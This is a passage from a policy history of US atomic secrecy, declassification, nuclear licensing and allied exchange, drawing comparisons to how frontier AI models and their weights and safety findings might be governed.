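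If these people had needed clearances, they would not automatically have lost their jobs for their criticism. The government's current guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debt and the handling of protected information, and do not list disagreement with policy. But a cleared employee normally has a lifelong duty to submit writing about her work for review before publishing it. An angry post on the day she resigned would break that rule if it touched on anything secret. Officials also have wide discretion over clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not review the merits of a refusal.

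The government would also be judging people who disagreed with it. Within days of the resignation, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". An honest official could still assess a critic fairly, but a researcher with a mortgage might not want to rely on that, and her colleagues would notice if she lost her clearance.

Clearance holders now have some protections that Oppenheimer lacked. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court sided with an engineer whose employer, a Navy contractor, had dismissed him after he lost his clearance. The Court held that the government needed clear authorization from Congress or the President to take away his job without letting him confront his accusers. Eisenhower created a hearing procedure for contractors' employees the next year. Since 2014, federal law has also forbidden agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation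 for reporting wrongdoing to inspectors general, senior officials or congressional committees. The law does not cover a thread on X, so the Anthropic researcher would have had to take his warning to an official to be protected, and the official might not have acted on it.

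## Declassification, Atoms for Peace and the 1955 Geneva conference

Atomic information was secret by default, so the government had to make a deliberate decision each time it released any. Officials made the first of these decisions within days of Hiroshima. By 1960 they had released nearly everything about civilian nuclear power, including some knowledge that was also useful for making bombs.

### The Smyth Report

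On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department gave the press a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained fission, the enrichment methods and the production of plutonium, but not how to build the bomb. The published book sold almost 127,000 copies in its first eight printings.

According to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials thought that releasing some information about the secret project would make the rest easier to protect. Scientists who had kept quiet for years were about to face questions from reporters and colleagues, and the Smyth Report showed them how much they could say. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

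Smyth and Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include. Each item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be something competent scientists already knew or could deduce, or else something that had no real bearing on bombs or that fifteen people in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, describes these as three tests that every item had to pass. But the text he quotes joins the last two with "or", which fits the report better, since much of it plainly had a bearing on bombs.

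The Army soon regretted disclosing in one sentence that an unexpected "poisoning" of the chain reaction had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Princeton University Press edition left the sentence out, so anyone who had both versions could identify it by comparing them.

### The Tolman committee

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for the rest of the project's information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Oppenheimer and Lawrence, reported within weeks. It doubted that concealing science could make the country safer in the long run. The committee wrote that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

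The committee sorted the project's work into three classes, which *Declassifying Classified Information* sets out in full. Basic science with little direct use in production or weapons could be released at once. Military facts, such as the number of bombs in the stockpile, had to wait for a real reduction in the threat of atomic war. The third class was science and technology that would be valuable in peacetime but also helped in making fissile material. The committee wanted its release date to depend on how likely and how near war seemed.

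The committee listed eight reasons for releasing an item and three against, one of which was damage to the government's patent position. The reasons for release included that outsiders already knew the information or could easily work it out. The committee refused to count the fact that a secret would not last as a reason to release it, which was sensible because keeping something secret for even two years may be worthwhile.

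President Truman approved the declassification policy in March 1946. The director of the laboratory that had produced a document checked it first. A scientist who knew the field then compared it with a declassification guide, which listed topics with a ruling on each. If the director and the scientist disagreed, a senior reviewer decided, and an Army officer at Oak Ridge gave the final approval. Reviewers received only the guides for their own fields, because the full set would have revealed the whole project. By the end of 1946 they had released about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought insignificant.

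The AEC kept the declassification system and sped it up. In 1947 about 120 reviewers considered some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. From 1948, laboratory directors could publish reports without review in fields where secrets were unlikely. For harder cases, the AEC asked whether release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. This test was looser than the 1946 Act's, which required that publication do no harm to security. The AEC's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude that any item met the Act's standard.

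Officials also withheld information for worse reasons. In 1947 and 1948 the AEC kept secret some documents on radiation experiments that the Manhattan Project had carried out on people. A federal advisory committee found in 1995 that the AEC's reasons included public relations and fear of lawsuits.

### Eisenhower's speech and the 1954 Act

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a declassified American account, notes that Eisenhower told the assembly the United States no longer had a monopoly on atomic knowledge.

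The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, had several purposes. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, argues that it was partly meant to distract from a huge buildup of American weapons. Eisenhower's aides suggested setting the American contribution at a figure the Soviets would find hard to match. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* gives more weight to a fear that Moscow would soon offer nuclear help to developing countries and win their support.

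The plan could not work under the 1946 Act, which barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. The 1954 Act allowed such exchanges under formal agreements in which the recipient promised not to use American help for weapons. It also let the AEC declassify information that could be published "without undue risk", a less strict standard than the 1946 Act's.

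The AEC gave American companies access to some data that remained classified. A company that could show a use for the information in its business could get an access permit, which let its employees read data classified as Confidential, the lowest level. The employees needed only an L clearance, which required a check of government records instead of the full investigation for a Q clearance. Without this access, the reactor licenses that the 1954 Act also introduced would have been of little use.

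Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers from AEC contractors reviewed 30,773 Secret reports that might interest industry. They declassified 10,916 and lowered 8,574 to Confidential, which made nearly two-thirds of the reports available to companies.

### Twelve days in Geneva

The United Nations held its conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy from August 8 to 20, 1955. Krige counts 73 countries and more than 900 journalists. According to the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference*, 1,428 participants attended and 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, of which the Americans wrote more than half. Time's *The Philosophers' Stone* quoted an American official who had predicted "a declassification fair", and the AEC reviewed about 11,000 documents for the conference.

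The American delegation published full engineering details, within the limits of security, of nuclear plants that were running or under construction. According to *Industrial Use of Atom*, a news report from the conference, the delegation also handed out eight volumes of data covering six types of reactor. It set up a working research reactor in the grounds, which qualified visitors could operate. About 50,000 people saw the reactor, and Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000. The Soviets described their first power station. They also released fission measurements that both sides had kept secret, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets*.

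The most sensitive release concerned reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Workers dissolve the fuel in acid and use a solvent to draw out the uranium and plutonium. The United States, Britain and Canada had met regularly since 1947 to agree on what to publish, but France was not in the group. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), the French chemist recalled that his country was therefore free to publish its method at Geneva. The French method was more or less the one the Americans and British used, and he thought they "weren't very happy". American papers at the conference also described the process. NTI, a nonproliferation group, notes that the standard version, PUREX, was first developed to make plutonium for weapons.

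The conference also gave the Americans a look at other countries' programs. Six days after it closed, the Atomic Energy Commission (1955) wrote that the material its staff had collected there should be of "considerable value to the intelligence community". Krige sees openness and surveillance as parts of the same policy, and reports that the Soviet scientists' competence surprised the American delegation.

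### Reactors, inspectors and India's bomb

By 1961 the United States had signed 39 agreements to help other countries with nuclear research. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, with inspections to check that countries were not diverting civilian material to weapons. The Arms Control Association credits ideas and institutions that began under Atoms for Peace with helping to stop weapons programs in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

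In February 1955 the AEC sold India ten tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons as graphite does, for Cirus, a research reactor that Canada was supplying. That September Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, told a State Department official that without effective controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay that used the PUREX method. According to a declassified telegram that Firstpost describes, Canadian inspectors found in 1968 that fuel had spent only a short time in the reactor, which yields plutonium better suited to bombs. They estimated that India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, despite having promised both suppliers peaceful use.

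The Arms Control Association's essay accepts that Atoms for Peace hastened the spread of nuclear technology and that India, Israel and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses. It attributes this more to weak enforcement than to the decision to share. For example, American rules ordinarily required countries to return used fuel to the United States for processing, but officials did not apply such rules strictly.

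Declassification probably mattered less in India's case than the reactor and the heavy water. The Geneva papers explained how to extract plutonium, but India needed the reactor and heavy water to produce it, and could have learned the extraction chemistry from the French. After the test, when it was too late to restrict the chemistry, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, the group was mainly meant to control transfers of reprocessing plants.

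### How the AEC could release knowledge in stages

In the mid-1990s the Energy Department estimated how much the government had released in each field.

| Field | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic atomic science | 100 percent | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100 percent | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About 50 percent | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About 50 percent | 1993 |

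The government could follow this order because it owned nearly all the documents and did not need a company's consent to publish or withhold them. The law also defined the secret fields, so officials could list topics in a guide and rule on each. This control weakened when other countries had the same knowledge, as the French paper showed.

The system also needed reviewers who understood the documents and had time to read them. The first reviewers had worked on the project. In early 1973, about 25 people at Los Alamos reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, about 470 per person per day, or roughly one a minute. They released 234,315. Congressional investigators later concluded that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos that year should have stayed secret. At that rate, this review alone would have released about 14,000 by mistake. The weapons reports found on the laboratory's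 open shelves during the *Progressive* case came from the same program.

### From open papers to closed models

AI research has gone the other way, from openness towards secrecy. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size and training data in detail, but the company did not release the weights. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The two motives are hard to separate, since a company that wants to protect its lead can describe its secrecy as caution. Meanwhile, Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, often without the training data.

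OpenAI tried a staged release of weights in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in August two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained for about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI could not control the release by withholding its own weights, because it had published the method.

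### Stages for weights and safety findings

A government that wanted to run a similar process for model weights would first need authority over them. It would have that authority over weights from a state laboratory because it would own them, as the AEC did with its laboratories' work. It would need a new law to cover private models, and developers abroad would still be as free to release their weights as France was to disclose its nuclear research in 1955.

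It would also need a way to judge each model. Reviewers can't learn what a model can do by reading its weights as they would read a report. The nearest substitute is to try to misuse the model before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared that version with closed models and with open models already available. The Tolman committee similarly asked whether outsiders already had the information. But testing a model before release would miss abilities that better methods later bring out.

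Officials would still have to decide how much danger was too much. Critics of the nuclear comparison say atomic energy has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, answers that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where that line lay. PUREX supports her point, since the same chemistry can serve a power company or a bomb program. A threshold for model weights would also be a negotiated judgment, which is a reason to publish the criteria but not to go without them.

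Access permits would be easier to apply to AI. A developer could let approved companies and researchers use a model on the developer's servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. This would work better than the AEC's permits in one respect, because a user who lost access could no longer use the model, whereas an engineer whose permit ended still remembered the Confidential reports he had read. But the user would still have the model's answers and could train a weaker copy on them.

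Safety findings fit the Tolman committee's method better than model weights do, because findings are reports, and reviewers can publish part of a report and withhold the rest. Suppose a laboratory finds a prompt that makes several companies' models give instructions for a cyberattack. It could immediately publish that the weakness exists and how it tested for it, give the affected companies the exact prompt, and publish the prompt after a fixed time for repairs. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for years, often with a 90-day limit. The limit matters because companies and officials both have reasons to hide embarrassing results, as the AEC did with the radiation experiments. An independent body should therefore decide on any delay.

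### Releases that nobody can undo

The Energy Department could reclassify documents that reviewers had released by mistake, and in the late 1970s it reclassified about 100 weapons reports. This kept the reports from new readers but did nothing about copies people already had. The law provided no way to reclassify information that officials had deliberately declassified, and Quist reports that two later reviews asked Congress to create one.

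Even so, anyone who read a published method for extracting plutonium still needed a reactor, fuel and a reprocessing plant, all of which governments could control. Someone who downloads published model weights needs only chips to run them and can train away the developer's safeguards, so a mistaken release is harder to contain.

The harm from publishing a model may fade faster, though. PUREX still produces plutonium fit for weapons, whereas GPT-2, which OpenAI held back from full release for nine months, is so weak by current standards that students train copies of it as an exercise. But a model that could really help someone make a dangerous virus would remain a threat for much longer, because better models would not make the virus any less deadly.

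## The return of private industry under license, 1954 to 1974

Power companies had little use for declassified reports because they could not legally run a reactor. The 1946 Act foresaw a role for private companies, and section 7 let the AEC license civilian uses of atomic energy, but almost nothing came of it. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, gave up state ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964 and broke up the AEC in 1974.

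### Why section 7 produced no industry

Once Congress had held the AEC's report on a new use for ninety days, the agency could issue licenses for it. Each license was nonexclusive and ran for a fixed period, and the AEC could revoke it at any time. An applicant had to show that its work justified the fissile material it would use up. If a license might help a company build a monopoly, Congress required the AEC to refuse it or, after consulting the Attorney General, attach conditions to prevent that.

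The 1946 Act kept utilities from running power reactors, the most valuable use of atomic energy. Section 7 barred licenses for any activity that produced fissile material, except in research and at the AEC's own plants, and a uranium-fueled reactor always makes some plutonium. The ban applied even if a utility promised to hand over all the plutonium. The Act let the AEC sell utilities surplus energy from its own reactors, but the cooling water from Hanford's early reactors was not hot enough to drive a turbine.

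Secrecy was the other obstacle. Data on making power from fissile material were Restricted Data, so a company could not work out whether a reactor would be profitable. In 1951 the AEC let four teams of power and chemical companies study its reactor data, but industry was still pressing for wider access in 1953. Few companies were in a hurry, though. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), forecasts at the time were that atomic power would eventually be important but was not needed immediately.

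### The 1954 Act and the first power stations

The government pushed for speed because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a nuclear power industry first. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it succeeded first. The 1954 Act made a commercial industry a national goal and let private companies own reactors under license.

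A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC issued if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. Once the company had built the plant and shown that it met every safety requirement, the AEC gave it a license to load fuel and operate. The 1954 Act set out this two-step process, which suited the AEC because nobody yet knew enough about large reactors to settle every safety question in advance.

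The government continued to own the fuel and the enrichment plants. Utilities leased their enriched uranium from the AEC, which also owned the plutonium that formed in their reactors.

The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was largely a government project. The AEC owned the reactor, which Westinghouse designed under Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's reactor program. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh power company, supplied the site and the turbine and bought the steam. The plant started up in December 1957, and its electricity cost roughly ten times as much as power from coal. But it established the pressurized-water design that most American reactors now use.

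In January 1955 the AEC announced the power demonstration reactor program for other plants. Utilities would pay to build and operate the plants, and the AEC would do research in its laboratories, subsidize some of the companies' own research, and lend fuel free of charge for seven years. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans, two of them without government help. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought progress was too slow. In 1956 they proposed a bill to have the AEC build six pilot plants itself, but Congress narrowly defeated it.

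### The Detroit reactor

The pressure for results soon affected a safety decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fissile material than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public.

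Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, then told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit, adding the word "conditional" to it.

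Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the two-step procedure. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor ran, and in 1966 a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues note in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the plant's other barriers. The expert panel's doubts were still reasonable, because it had asked for evidence before construction and the AEC had let the company provide it afterwards.

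### Price-Anderson and the liability cap

Reactor builders worried more about lawsuits than about licenses. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident could cost far more. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress provided more protection.

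The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed that August, added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance. It capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, and victims could receive more only if Congress voted for it. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the sponsors, picked the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". Earlier that year, an AEC study had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The study made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but on its figures the full $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage, leaving no money to compensate for the deaths.

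Anderson used the industry's need for insurance to get reforms that the AEC opposed. He added them to the insurance bill, and the AEC accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The reforms made the expert panel a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on license applications, and required a public hearing on each application.

In 1975, Congress began shifting the government's share of the risk to reactor owners, who are now jointly responsible for up to roughly $16 billion in claims. Insurers paid about $71 million after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, well within the original limit.

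### Private fuel and the reactor boom

On August 26, 1964, President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964), which ended compulsory state ownership of fissile material. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it the most significant change to atomic energy law in ten years. Utilities could now buy uranium and pay the AEC to enrich it, and leasing ended in 1973. The AEC kept its power to regulate the material even when private companies owned it.

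The government also kept the enrichment plants, which could make bomb material. Under the current statute, *42 USC 2061* (OpenJurist), it still owns every production plant except small research facilities, licensed plants and some others.

Orders for reactors were rising by the time Johnson signed. In 1963 General Electric had offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. The company expected to lose money on it but hoped it would attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Most of the new plants were far larger than any the industry had experience running. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had approved 38 larger plants.

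Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent. Delays in issuing construction permits infuriated the utilities, but accounts differ on how long they were. Walker and Wellock say the average permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, while Longstreth and colleagues give 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970.

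### Why Congress split the AEC

The AEC had to promote nuclear power and also protect the public from it. In 1956 the Joint Committee's staff considered separate agencies but advised against them, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit good people. In 1961 the AEC moved regulation out of its general manager's office, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation.

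Emergency cooling made the conflict obvious. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, backup systems must flood the core before it melts. Earlier safety planning had relied on the containment building to hold in the radiation if those systems failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in the new, larger reactors a melted core might break through the containment. This made the backup cooling essential, and in late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC tested it on a small electrically heated model in Idaho. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

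The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that the systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee. It rushed out interim rules in June 1971 to avoid holding up licenses. The public hearings that followed took 135 days, and some of the AEC's own experts criticized the rules.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had ignored its duty to weigh the environmental effects of new plants. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told industry leaders that the agency would act as a "referee" and would no longer fight their battles. Congress went further and replaced the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025), the NRC and a separate agency for energy research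 took over from the AEC on January 19, 1975.

The change of agency did not immediately change attitudes. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission reported that some of the AEC's old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power survived in important NRC offices below the top level. The NRC then shifted its attention from licensing new plants to watching existing ones, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

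### Did the monopoly hold nuclear power back?

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023) that the AEC put weapons before electricity, discredited nuclear energy through its environmental record, and left behind an overregulated industry.

Erwin is right about the AEC's priorities and its record. But the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954 and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956, both under state ownership, so a state monopoly could build power stations when the government wanted them. American utilities were also slow to invest after 1954, even with free fuel and subsidized research. The 1946 Act probably delayed American nuclear power by a few years at most. Erwin's claim that peaceful development could have cut the cost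 of electricity to almost nothing is much weaker, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant.

Whether regulation then stifled the industry is harder to determine. Energy Department figures for 75 reactors show that building costs rose, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt |
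|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

The AEC, which was not considered hostile to nuclear power, issued the permits for at least 56 of these reactors. Many were still under construction when the NRC took over, however, and builders had to redo work to meet new rules. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first of two reactors took six years to go from construction permit to operating license, which it received in 1976. The second, which was partway through construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, took thirteen years and received its license in 1987.

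Regulation therefore explains part of the increase. Poor forecasting explains some of it too, since even the earliest group cost twice what its builders expected, and companies were scaling up designs they had barely tested. Orders also collapsed too early for the reaction to Three Mile Island to be the cause. Utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled all those they had ordered since 1974, as growth in electricity demand slowed.

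A later attempt to revive nuclear construction supports the same conclusion. The NRC's budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and it increased its staff by about a third to handle new applications. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors, but cheap natural gas and weak demand made most of them not worth building. Builders started four and finished two, at a cost of more than $30 billion.

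### Did central oversight make it safe?

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies take the opposite view from Erwin. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they credit the 1954 Act's central federal oversight with letting the United States commercialize nuclear technology "safely and securely".

Much of this is true of power reactors. By 1990 more than 100 of them supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, and the worst accident, Three Mile Island, caused no detectable harm to public health. Their safety record is also far better than that of the AEC's own weapons plants, such as Hanford, where the agency inspected itself and could classify the results. Outside experts reviewed private reactors, and their reports and the hearings were public, because Anderson had insisted on this in 1957.

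Their argument is weakest in its praise for a single regulator. The AEC was that regulator, and Congress abolished it because it also promoted the industry. Much of the improvement in how plants ran came later, under the NRC. In the 1980s American reactors produced just over 60 percent of their potential output, less than those in France, Japan or Germany. By 2000 the American reactors had begun to exceed 90 percent, and the companies that ran them deserve much of the credit.

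Neither account covers in much depth the balance between promoting nuclear energy and keeping it safe, which is still shifting. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's rules.

### Licensing AI instead of owning it

Licensing would be an alternative to state ownership of AI. Companies would keep their models, and the government would decide which activities needed a license. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

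*Approval before operation.* A developer could be required to get one permit before a very large training run and another before using the model. The second would have to cover use inside the company as well as public release, because a finished model can be used immediately, unlike a finished reactor, which still needs fuel. Douglas's warning applies here too, since a regulator would find it hard to refuse a model on which a company had just spent billions. The first permit would therefore have to set out which test results would block the second.

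Nuclear licensing would be too slow for AI. If a permit for an AI model took 37 months, as Longstreth and colleagues report for nuclear permits in 1970, the compute needed to match the model would halve about four times before the company could use it, at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024. An AI regulator would need deadlines of weeks, and enough staff to meet them when applications surged.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to station two inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant. Government staff could work inside AI companies in the same way, reading test results and incident reports. But unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a model can be copied and run in many data centers. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the physicist Koonin considers it broadly feasible to regulate how companies use AI domestically. He argues that worldwide limits on frontier development are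 much harder to enforce than limits on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is harder to verify.

There is little reason to copy the liability cap. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because companies would not build reactors without it, but AI companies have built frontier models with no such protection. A cap would also reduce their incentive to be careful. If Congress ever did offer one, it should follow Anderson's bargain and require published safety reviews in return.

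Section 7's antitrust test may be the most neglected part of the 1946 Act. Licensing tends to favor big companies, which can afford the paperwork, so a test like it would make the regulator check whether a license strengthened a monopoly. The 1954 Act required an antitrust review of commercial licenses, but the AEC licensed the early power reactors as research projects, which were exempt. Congress closed this gap in 1970, and regulators then made some utilities share their transmission lines or their plants' output with smaller competitors. An AI regulator could similarly require a dominant company to sell computing power or access to its models on fair terms.

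### Starting from private ownership

In 1954 the government could offer companies fuel, secret data and the best laboratories in return for obedience, and soon it could offer insurance as well. No company had a reactor business yet, so one that was refused a license lost only its plans. AI companies already own their models and sell them to millions of people, so a license requirement would take away a freedom they now have. They would fight it in Congress and in court, where some of their speech and property arguments would be serious.

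Licensing is still possible. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required drug companies to show that new products were safe before selling them, although the industry had always been private. The law exempted many drugs already on the market. An AI law could do the same for existing models, and the exemption would matter less each year as companies replaced them.

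The government's lack of expertise would be harder to fix. The AEC had built reactors and could ask its own laboratories whether a company's design was sound, but it still fell behind when applications surged. An AI regulator would have to hire many of its reviewers from the companies it supervised, or rely on those companies' tests.

An AI regulator would also have less leverage than the AEC had over a company that broke the rules. Until 1964 the government owned the fuel, so the AEC could recall it. A regulator could order a company to switch off a model, or tell cloud providers to stop supplying computing power, but either order would work only while the company held the only copies of the weights.

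## Allies shut out and rivals that caught up

The AEC had no power outside the United States, but Congress also wanted to keep atomic technology out of foreign hands. The rules it wrote for this hurt the country's wartime partners most and did little to slow the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

### The ban on foreign exchange

Section 10 of the Act banned the exchange of industrial information with other nations, and the U.S. Congress meant the ban to last until it could declare international safeguards "effective and enforceable". The ban was broader than it sounds because it covered reactors, which can also make plutonium. Weapon data were classed as Restricted Data, and the penalties for disclosing them applied even when the recipient was an ally.

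Section 5 of the Act barred the AEC from supplying fissile material to a foreign government or for any use outside American jurisdiction, and gave it no discretion to make exceptions. It could license exports of uranium ore if it saw no harm in them. The Act set no such limit on radioactive by-products, and from 1947 the AEC shipped them to foreign hospitals and laboratories.

Under Section 8, if the Senate approved a treaty, or Congress approved another kind of international agreement, any part of the Act that conflicted with it would lose its force. But this applied only to agreements made after the Act became law. Roosevelt and Truman had already made several with Britain and Canada, and Congress had approved none of them.

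### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists led much of the early research on the bomb, then joined the American project. The *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, set the terms. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. Scientists in the same field would exchange research fully, but sharing information about building large plants needed a special arrangement each time. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the President considered fair.

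In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

Atomic cooperation with Britain had broken down before Congress passed the Act. Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Britain announced it would build large plutonium reactors and asked for American help. American officials worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also feared having to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset talks there on international control. Truman told Clement Attlee, the British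 prime minister, that he had understood the memorandum on cooperation to cover only basic science.

Senator McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. That may be true of McMahon, but Truman's officials knew about the agreement and were already refusing what Britain wanted. The Act turned their refusal into law, which a more generous president could not easily reverse.

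### The British bomb

Britain passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946. The act put the Minister of Supply in charge of atomic energy and let him take over materials and plants by compulsory purchase, whereas the American law gave the AEC title to fissile material automatically.

On January 8, 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to develop an atomic bomb. According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022), they knew the country could not afford it, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin wanted "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Security mattered as well as prestige, since NATO did not yet exist and Britain could not count on American protection.

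Britain wanted its own bomb before the American ban. Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make bombs, and nobody challenged him. But the ban forced Britain to repeat expensive work that its own scientists had helped with in the United States.

The United States also needed uranium ore from Britain. Under a 1946 arrangement the two countries split new supplies equally, and Britain was piling up more than it could use while the American plants ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the Americans would get most of the ore and that the two sides would exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. The deal replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the American promise to seek British consent before using the bomb. Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than the British wanted, and blames the 1946 Act.

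Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast on October 3, 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos during the war. Canada, which had started a reactor in September 1945, chose not to build weapons, though it later supplied India with the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

### How exchange resumed

The exchange agreements under the 1954 Act covered reactors and the production of fissile material, but the current law, as published by GovInfo, still excludes weapon design from this kind of cooperation. Britain signed one agreement on civil uses and another on military information in June 1955.

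A 1958 amendment went further, letting the President transfer the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, and nuclear material for use in weapons, but only to a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" (U.S. Congress, 1958). Only Britain qualified, according to Lowry (2018).

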